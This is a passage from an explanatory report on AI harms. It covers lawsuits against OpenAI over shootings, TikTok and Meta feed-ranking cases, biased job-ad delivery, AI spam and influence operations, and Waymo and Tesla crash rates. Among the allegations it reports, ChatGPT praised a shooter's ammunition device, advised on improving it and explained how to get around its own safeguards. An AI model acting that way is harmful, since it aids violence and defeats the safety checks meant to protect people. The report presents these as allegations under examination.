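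Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have filed 41 lawsuits. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), the plaintiffs say that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, while OpenAI says the threat didn't meet its threshold for doing so.

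This claim concerns a decision by people at OpenAI, and the company would face it even if the chatbot had replied perfectly. A separate claim is that ChatGPT itself made things worse. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarizes two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, the later of which relied on unnamed sources. According to the articles, ChatGPT praised an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its own safeguards.

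OpenAI asked a federal court in California in November 2026 to dismiss all the suits. It makes two main arguments:

- **It had no duty to warn.** People generally have no legal duty to report what a stranger might do. California makes an exception for psychotherapists whose patients threaten someone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that the exception should apply because ChatGPT acted much like a therapist for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.
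- **Free speech protects the conversations.** OpenAI says that chatbot conversations deserve the same protection under the First Amendment as books and video games. An obvious objection is that a book doesn't tailor its next page to a reader who has just described a plan. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to accept a similar argument from Character.AI in the Setzer case at that early stage.

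OpenAI also has a practical argument against a duty to warn, which is that it could produce a flood of false alarms. Suppose that 80 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and that a detector flags 99% of them but also 0.1% of everyone else. It would catch 79 attackers and about 800,000 innocent people, or roughly 10,000 for each attacker. (These numbers are invented, but any rare crime gives a similar result.) No police force could follow up so many reports, and innocent users would be visited by police because they had written a short story or had a bad day. But the argument is much weaker once trained staff have read the conversations. If the plaintiffs are right about the two employees, those employees had already done the sorting that the detector can't do. Soon after the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it had changed its criteria and would now report such an account.

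No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for the shooting. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed. Most are due out on 8 December, but those about weapons and explosives will stay private for now, according to The Canadian Press. Corley wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The conversations should show whether the magazine's account is accurate, but not what Van Rootselaar would have done without ChatGPT.

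The claims over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are at a similar stage. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replies that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct. Reese Gourley, who survived the attack, filed another suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

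Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

Nobody has a good estimate of how often chatbots contribute to violence. The AI Incident Database's editor groups violence with self-harm and bad advice instead of counting it separately. The 82 violent messages in the Stanford-led study came from people the researchers selected because something had gone wrong. The public mainly learns of cases after an attack, when investigators obtain the attacker's chats. If a chatbot talked someone out of violence, or a company's warning prevented an attack, there would usually be no lawsuit or news story to count.

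## How do recommendation systems and automated posting tools cause harm?

A recommendation system decides what millions of people see, and an automated posting tool can fill their feeds and inboxes with unchecked text, whereas a chatbot harms people one conversation at a time. Researchers understand fairly well how recommendation systems and posting tools work, but not how much harm they do. A US jury has found against some of the largest platforms, and the European Commission has done so provisionally, but most experiments that changed people's feeds produced small effects or none.

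### How a feed is ranked

Platforms differ in the details, but most rank a feed in roughly these steps:

1. The system picks a few hundred or a few thousand candidates from millions of posts, mostly ones that resemble what this user or similar users have watched before.
2. A model predicts how the user will react to each candidate, such as the chance of a like and the number of seconds the user will watch.
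3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds the results into a score.
4. The user sees the posts with the highest scores first, usually after some adjustment for variety.
5. The system records what the user does and corrects its predictions.

An internal TikTok document that Ben Smith described in the New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021) gives a simplified formula for the score:

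$$P_{like}V_{like} + P_{comment}V_{comment} + E_{playtime}V_{playtime} + P_{play}V_{play}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of an action, $E_{playtime}$ is the expected viewing time, and each $V$ is a weight. Choosing the weights is a business decision, and a company that wants people to stay longer can raise the weight on viewing time.

Suppose four posts are candidates for a teenager's feed. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the last term of the formula. A like is worth 10 points, a comment 20, and each expected second of viewing 1.

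| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected seconds | Score | Score next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | 20% | 2% | 12 | 14.4 | 10.9 |
| Diet diary | 5% | 2% | 13 | 13.9 | 19.9 |
| Cat | 30% | 1% | 10 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Recipe | 10% | 1% | 11 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

The teenager sees the football video first and swipes past it after 5 seconds, then watches the diet diary for 25 seconds without tapping "like". If the system moves each estimate of viewing time halfway toward the actual time, the estimate for football drops to 8.5 seconds and the estimate for diet videos rises to 19. The next diet video scores 19.9 and goes to the top. If the next batch of candidates contains ten diet videos with similar scores, all ten appear before the cat video.

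The teenager could press a "not interested" button, but if that takes only 5 points off the diet video's score, the video still scores 14.9 and comes first.

The system can make this calculation without identifying dieting as a topic, let alone a dangerous one. It also counts the teenager's viewing time the same way even if they kept watching out of worry or disgust. For most people the loop supplies more of something harmless, such as football, which is why these systems are popular. It does harm when the material that holds someone's attention is also bad for them in large amounts.

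Some direct evidence shows that people don't always prefer what holds their attention. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users with those they would have seen in order of posting. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users didn't prefer the algorithm's political tweets. Ranking by what users said they wanted would have reduced the hostile material, but it might also have shown people more from their own political side.

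### The TikTok cases

In November 2024 seven French families sued TikTok in the judicial court in Créteil, near Paris, alleging that its algorithm showed their teenagers videos promoting suicide, self-harm and eating disorders (CNN, 2024). Two of the teenagers took their own lives at 15. The families, members of a collective called Algos Victima, want the court to recognize TikTok's responsibility for letting such content circulate, according to JURIST's *Parents of teen suicide victims lead lawsuit against TikTok in France* (2024). In June 2026 the collective filed another complaint, on behalf of sixteen families, for "abus de faiblesse", a French offence that covers exploiting a vulnerable person. Authiat (2026) reports in *« Urgence sanitaire »* that the complaint followed the suicides of five teenage girls.

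These are still allegations, and they raise the same question of causation as the suits against OpenAI. A teenager who is already unhappy may seek out sad videos, and the feed then supplies more. The families would need to show that the additional videos contributed to the harm.

The European Commission can find that a very large platform broke the law without proving that it injured a particular person, because the Digital Services Act requires such platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to do either. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

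The announcement nearly matches the invented example. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission found that the "not interested" button may not change the feed enough because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time to recommend content.

Citing Commission officials, Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. The officials argue that one such video is harmless but watching hundreds in a row is harmful. TikTok therefore couldn't fix the problem by removing individual videos.

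TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can now inspect the Commission's file and reply. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

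For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and its partners set up automated TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. Some of the accounts rewatched videos about mental health. After five to six hours, almost half the videos shown to those accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as were shown to accounts with no such interest. The test shows that the feed can narrow quickly, but not how often real teenagers behave this way or what happens to them.

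TikTok may have better evidence. Martin reports that the company tested changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, and withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. That group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. His feed had shown him one video after another about sadness and suicide. Withholding a change from some users is a normal way to measure its effect, but it is much harder to defend when the change is a safety feature and the users include children. If TikTok compared the mental health of the two groups, the result would bear on the Commission's case more directly than any outside study.

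In February 2026, the European Commission reached a separate preliminary finding on TikTok's "addictive design", which covers infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications as well as the recommendation system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission calls for effective screen-time breaks because users can easily dismiss the existing ones.

### The verdict against Meta and Google

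On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or KGM. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and testified that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

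Because US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, Kaley's lawyers attacked the design of the apps, including infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether defective design was responsible, not whether the companies had created those problems. The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor. Meta said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube isn't a social media site.

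The jury heard five weeks of evidence, including internal documents, and deliberated for more than 40 hours, according to Newsday (2026). Its verdict deserves some weight, but it concerns one person and isn't specifically about ranking. An app could have infinite scroll and notifications without any machine learning, so it's debatable how much of this harm belongs in a count of AI incidents.

The verdict may not stand either. The trial judge refused to overturn it in June 2026, and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube said it planned to appeal too. About 2,000 similar suits were pending at the time of the verdict. Meta has since settled one that was due for trial in November 2026, so no jury will rule on its conduct in that case (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November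 trial*, 2026).

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments make it easier to tell what a feed causes, because researchers assign feeds to users at random. The largest ones took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics study users who had consented.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. Users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts but about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, apparently because the ranking had been pushing it down. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) also found no measurable change in attitudes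 when they cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third.

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down without X's cooperation. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to X's ranked feed or its chronological one.

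| Study | Users | Change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,400 on Facebook and 21,400 on Instagram | Chronological feed for three months | None detected on polarization or political knowledge |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,400 on Facebook | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected on eight measures |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | More or fewer hostile posts for ten days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth toward the other party |
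| Gauthier and colleagues | About 5,000 on X | Ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks | More conservative views on some issues after switching the ranking on; no comparable change after switching it off |

Meta went a bit too far in taking the 2020 results as evidence that its main features don't by themselves cause harmful polarization. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* that Meta made emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment, so the ordinary feed used for comparison contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

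The X study suggests another reason for the null results. Its participants began following conservative activists recommended by the ranked feed, and kept following them after the ranking was turned off. Three months without ranking may therefore do little to undo the effects of years of it. All these experiments also changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. If a whole platform changed, people would presumably post different things too.

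These results provide little evidence about the French families or Kaley, because the outcomes were political and the participants were adults. The closest large experiment on mood removed the platforms altogether. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate an account for six weeks before the 2020 election. The sample included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Quitting Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

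That average effect is small, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few users. If 1% of users got much worse and the rest barely changed, the average would be similar. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of everything else on the app, such as arguments with relatives.

### Job advertisements

The same kind of ranking determines who sees an advertisement. PPC Land mentions a Facebook incident from Paligo's analysis in which job advertisements went disproportionately to men, regardless of the audience the advertiser had requested.

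In the best-known test, reported in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for real kinds of jobs and asked for the same audience each time. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Pictures alone were enough to cause a skew, even when the researchers made them almost fully transparent, so that people saw a blank square but software could still read the image. Users' reactions to the pictures therefore couldn't explain the skew, and Facebook's own predictions had to be involved.

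A small difference in predictions can lead to a large difference in who sees an advertisement, because each advertising slot goes to one winner. If the model expects men to click on a lumber advertisement slightly more often than women, the advertisement is worth slightly more when the viewer is a man, and it may win nearly all the auctions for male viewers.

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether qualifications explain why some job advertisements reach more men than others. They advertised two delivery jobs with similar requirements, one at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and one at Instacart, whose shoppers are mostly women. On Facebook, the Domino's advertisement reached a more male audience. There was no such skew on LinkedIn, so the skew isn't an unavoidable result of selling advertisements by auction.

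Competition between advertisers, as well as prediction, can skew who sees an advertisement. For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran a gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. It reached over 20% more men than women, although women who saw it were more likely to click. Advertisers pay more to reach young women, so others had outbid the researchers for that audience.

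Facebook responded to the 2019 study by saying it opposed discrimination and was considering changes to its delivery system. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements, Meta agreed to build a tool to bring an advertisement's audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. It later extended the tool to job and credit advertisements in the United States. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had still discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users.

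### How automated posting works

An automated posting operation needs text, accounts, a schedule and an audience. A language model writes the text and can reword it so that no two messages match, which lets most of them past filters that look for repeated wording. Generated faces make the accounts look real, and an image search can't find an earlier copy of a new face as it could with a stolen photograph. A script publishes the posts during plausible waking hours. To reach an audience, the operators can buy advertisements, have their accounts like and share one another's posts, or hope that a platform's ranking system promotes some of them.

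The spam program AkiraBot needed little human work to send tailored marketing messages to small businesses. Delamotte and Walter (2025) analyzed it for the security company SentinelOne in *AkiraBot*. The program collected text from a business's website, sent it to an OpenAI model with instructions to write a marketing message, and posted the result through the site's contact form or chat window. The messages promoted dubious services for improving search rankings. Each one mentioned the business's own work, so it looked like a personal approach. The program also had tools to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block such programs. Delamotte and Walter found from its logs that it had spammed more than 80,000 websites since September 2024. OpenAI disabled the operators' access after SentinelOne contacted it.

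NewsBreak, a popular US news app, caused harm apparently without intending to deceive anyone. On Christmas Eve 2023 it carried a story about a deadly shooting in Bridgeton, New Jersey, that the local police called entirely false, and it took the story down four days later. A Reuters investigation in June 2024 found at least 40 instances since 2021 of erroneous stories, fictitious bylines or material copied from competitors. A food charity in Colorado said it had to turn people away because NewsBreak had published the wrong times for its handouts.

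Atherton describes a third operation, Incident 1466 in Bulgaria, as a network of allegedly fake Facebook profiles, with purportedly AI-generated pictures, that amplified the posts of the political party There Is Such a People before an election in 2026. The posts could have been accurate, but the profiles misled people about how many supported them. Facebook's ranking may have treated the activity as a sign of interest and shown the posts to more real voters.

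Profile pictures with AI-generated faces seem to be rare overall. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and Prevalence of Fake Social Media Profiles with AI-Generated Faces*, estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active Twitter accounts used one. That was still around 10,000 daily active accounts, and image generators have improved a good deal since then.

### How many people does it reach or persuade?

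People who read AI-generated propaganda seem to find it convincing. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested this on 8,221 Americans for *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024). Without reading an article, 24.4% of participants agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a version written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Current models write much better, so their texts are probably at least as persuasive.

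But the people who read those articles in the study were paid to do so, and most operations struggle to find readers. In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert campaigns that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale of impact, which means that they posted on several platforms without reaching real communities.

Exposure can also be very uneven. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand. They found that 1% of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. A tool that produces ten times as many posts for the same small audience would probably not change that result much.

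Networks can use advertising to gain more followers. In December 2019 Facebook removed a network linked to the BL, a US-based media company. Some of the network's accounts had used generated faces. The network had spent nearly $9.5 million on advertisements, and about 55 million accounts followed at least one of its pages. Some of those accounts may have been fake, and following a page doesn't necessarily mean reading its posts.

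A platform's ranking system can give spammers and scammers a free audience. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Facebook's feed showed such images to people who didn't follow the pages. One image was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Many viewers didn't realize that the images were AI-generated, and some of the pages used their audience to sell products that didn't exist or to send people to low-quality websites.

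The volume of generated material is a poor guide to its effect. The 80,000 websites AkiraBot spammed indicate how much nuisance it caused, but nobody knows how many of their owners bought anything. How many people see a post depends heavily on whether someone pays to promote it or a recommendation system recommends it.

### The maker and the spreader

Some incidents clearly involve only one of these two kinds of system. AkiraBot delivered its messages directly, without a recommendation feed. The complaint in the French case is about TikTok's recommendations, and it would apply even if people had filmed all the videos.

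Many other incidents involve both a tool that makes content and a system that spreads it. In the Bridgeton case, NewsBreak said the false information came from another website, which it named. An analyst would look at that website's writing tool to learn what made the story, and at NewsBreak, which selects stories for each user, to learn how it reached readers. Atherton filed the incident with errors in formal records, alongside fabricated legal citations, rather than under either kind of tool. AkiraBot is under cybersecurity and the Bulgarian network is under politics, so someone looking for automated posting tools would have to search all three groups.

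One incident can involve more than one system, so the database's definition doesn't settle which system caused the harm. If an AI-generated image misleads many people because a feed promoted it, the harm may have depended on both the image generator and the feed.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a US federal appeals court considered the death of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson after TikTok recommended another user's video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so the law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts didn't block the claim.

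Paligo's figures mix where harm spread (19% on social media) with who started it (15.1% by unknown scammers). A single deepfake advertisement on Facebook can add to both percentages.

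## How dangerous are self-driving cars and robots by comparison?

Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo also appears regularly in the AI Incident Database, and at least six of the 18 physical-world incidents that Atherton listed for May to July 2026 involve it, more than any other company. The database doesn't record how far the cars drove, so a company can appear in it often and still have a low crash rate. There is much less evidence on Tesla's cars and on other robots, and nobody can yet say whether a robotaxi ride is more or less dangerous than a conversation with a chatbot.

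### Counts, rates and total harm

To find out how dangerous a system is to use, we have to divide the number of harms by exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred (miles driven, for example, or conversations held):

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{harms}}{\text{exposure}}$$

The total harm to expect also depends on how bad each case is:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{rate} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{average severity}$$

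Here is an example with invented numbers, using money as the measure of severity.

| | Chatbot | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1 billion conversations | 1 million trips |
| Harmful incidents | 500 | 50 |
| Incidents per million uses | 0.5 | 50 |
| Average damage per incident | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected damage per use | $0.001 | $0.50 |
| Total damage | $1 million | $500,000 |

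The robot has a tenth as many incidents as the chatbot, but it is 100 times as likely to do harm each time it is used. The chatbot still does twice as much damage overall because people use it so much. The incident count alone isn't much help to a city or a government. A city deciding whether to allow the robot on its sidewalks needs to know the rate of harm per use, while a government deciding which problem to tackle first may care more about the total damage.

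The count may also be a poor record of what happened. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which their co-author McGregor founded, with official records from California. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, so its figures don't depend on what journalists choose to cover. The database recorded zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the database was almost no guide to which months had more collisions.

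Abraham and colleagues also found that the number of incidents stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the rate per million miles fell slightly. They take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, kept the count up. That's plausible, but the fall in the rate could be due to chance (p = 0.274).

### Crashes reported to the US regulator

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. It distinguishes two kinds of system. With an automated driving system, such as Waymo's, the car does all the driving under set conditions. With a Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time.

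Companies had filed 3,773 reports on automated driving by August 2026. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counts 2,668 distinct incidents among them, after removing duplicates, parking-lot incidents and cases where the automation wasn't confirmed to be on. Paligo's roughly 212 incidents with vehicles and mobile robots (15.1% of its total) are less than a tenth of that number, even though they also cover driver assistance, other kinds of robot, other countries and earlier years.

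If the database's editors gave each of those 2,668 incidents its own ID, vehicle incidents would outnumber Paligo's 689 software-only incidents by almost four to one. A fair comparison would also require a separate ID for every chatbot error of similar importance, and nobody knows how many of those there are. The ranking in the headlines therefore depends heavily on which small events the database includes.

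Many of these events are also minor. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

The count also rises with the amount of driving. After some further exclusions, Jang's data contain 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and another 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024 and 271 million by June 2026, so their total mileage grew more than fivefold while total crashes in Jang's data roughly tripled. The comparison is rough because Jang's data include every company's crashes and NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage in June 2025.

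Driver-assistance crashes need a separate count because the reporting rules differ. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report a driver-assistance crash only if somebody died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, companies must also report crashes that cause enough property damage. Comparing the two counts directly would make driver assistance look safer than it is.

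An early count found 392 crashes involving cars with driver-assistance systems between July 2021 and May 2022, including 273 involving Teslas, according to techyes' *Nhtsa adas self driving crash data tesla*, a copy of a 2022 news story. The total has grown since. Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than its rivals, and its cars send crash data directly to the company, while other carmakers may never learn of a crash unless the owner complains. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

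NHTSA's reports can't show how dangerous self-driving cars are by comparison, because the agency doesn't require companies to submit their mileage. Wiacek (2026), of NHTSA, analyzed 1,493 automated-driving crashes up to June 2025 in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. Espeland (2026), also of NHTSA, described the same crashes in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, with a note that "no safety claims are being made".

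### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate an incident rate per mile. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US auto insurers, used that mileage in a July 2026 preprint, which journal reviewers had not yet approved.

Self-driving cars are hard to compare with human drivers, mainly because Waymo has had to report even scratches, while human drivers often don't report dents. More than half of American crashes are never reported to the police. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

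Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. That is 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles:

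| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | Through June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. The company doesn't count a crash in this category until it gets the police report, so the 3 could go up.

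Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, they were 91% less likely than human drivers to rear-end someone and 40% less likely to be rear-ended, though the second result could be due to chance. In Waymo's newer figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, almost half of their total injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169.

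Jang found a similar pattern across all the companies that report to NHTSA. In fairly serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. This comparison shows how the crashes differ but doesn't measure how often they happen.

Waymo's employees wrote many of the papers behind the company's figures, mostly in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. The study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers. IIHS is more independent, but Waymo's website quotes the IIHS chief research officer under the heading of research partners, and the IIHS study relied on Waymo for the mileage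 and crash descriptions.

### Objections to the Waymo figures

In the table, Waymo's estimate of the human injury-crash rate is two and a half times IIHS's. Waymo raises its estimate to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they matter a lot in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Part of the gap is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban area. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues'.

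Another weakness is that the companies' crash descriptions can omit police involvement. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions, and it labeled 46% of the crashes with a known police agency as too minor to report because the descriptions never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues could have made similar mistakes, since they found that police were involved in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor. Adding 16% of Waymo's 308 minor driverless crashes to the original 64 raises the total to about 113, or 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate.

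In Jang's comparison, 66% of the crashes with human drivers involved an injury, compared with 28% of the driverless ones. Empty cars explain some of this gap, since nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%.

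Fatal crashes are too rare to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in one fatal crash for about every 45 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in 50 million miles could easily be luck. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have the same record about a third of the time. In 271 million miles, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes, so the difference would be clear only if Waymo had been in no more than one. Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion.

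The results also apply only to the places where Waymo has driven. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and none of Waymo's cities gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues add that beating human drivers doesn't make a car "safe", since the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. The Swiss Re study partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with drivers of newer cars, a tougher benchmark, and still found that Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

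*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurance companies, is asking for credible data on the cause, severity and repair cost of losses, as well as their number. These details matter because even a rare crash can be expensive if it destroys a car full of sensors.

A crash rate also misses harm that doesn't involve a crash. In Atherton's list, a Waymo car reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin (Incident 1543), and another entered light-rail tracks in Phoenix, prompting the passenger to get out (Incident 1541). Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car allegedly contributed. Waymo says it excludes them because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. Delaying an ambulance could do more harm than dozens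 of minor collisions, and for harm of this kind the incident database is more useful than the crash statistics.

None of this evidence covers the rest of the industry. Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

### Tesla's robotaxis and Tesla's driver assistance

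Tesla has both kinds of system, and people often mix them up. It started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a human safety monitor in each car. The service had reported 14 crashes by February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Two of them caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Audacy later reported a fifteenth crash, when the service still had fewer than 40 cars.

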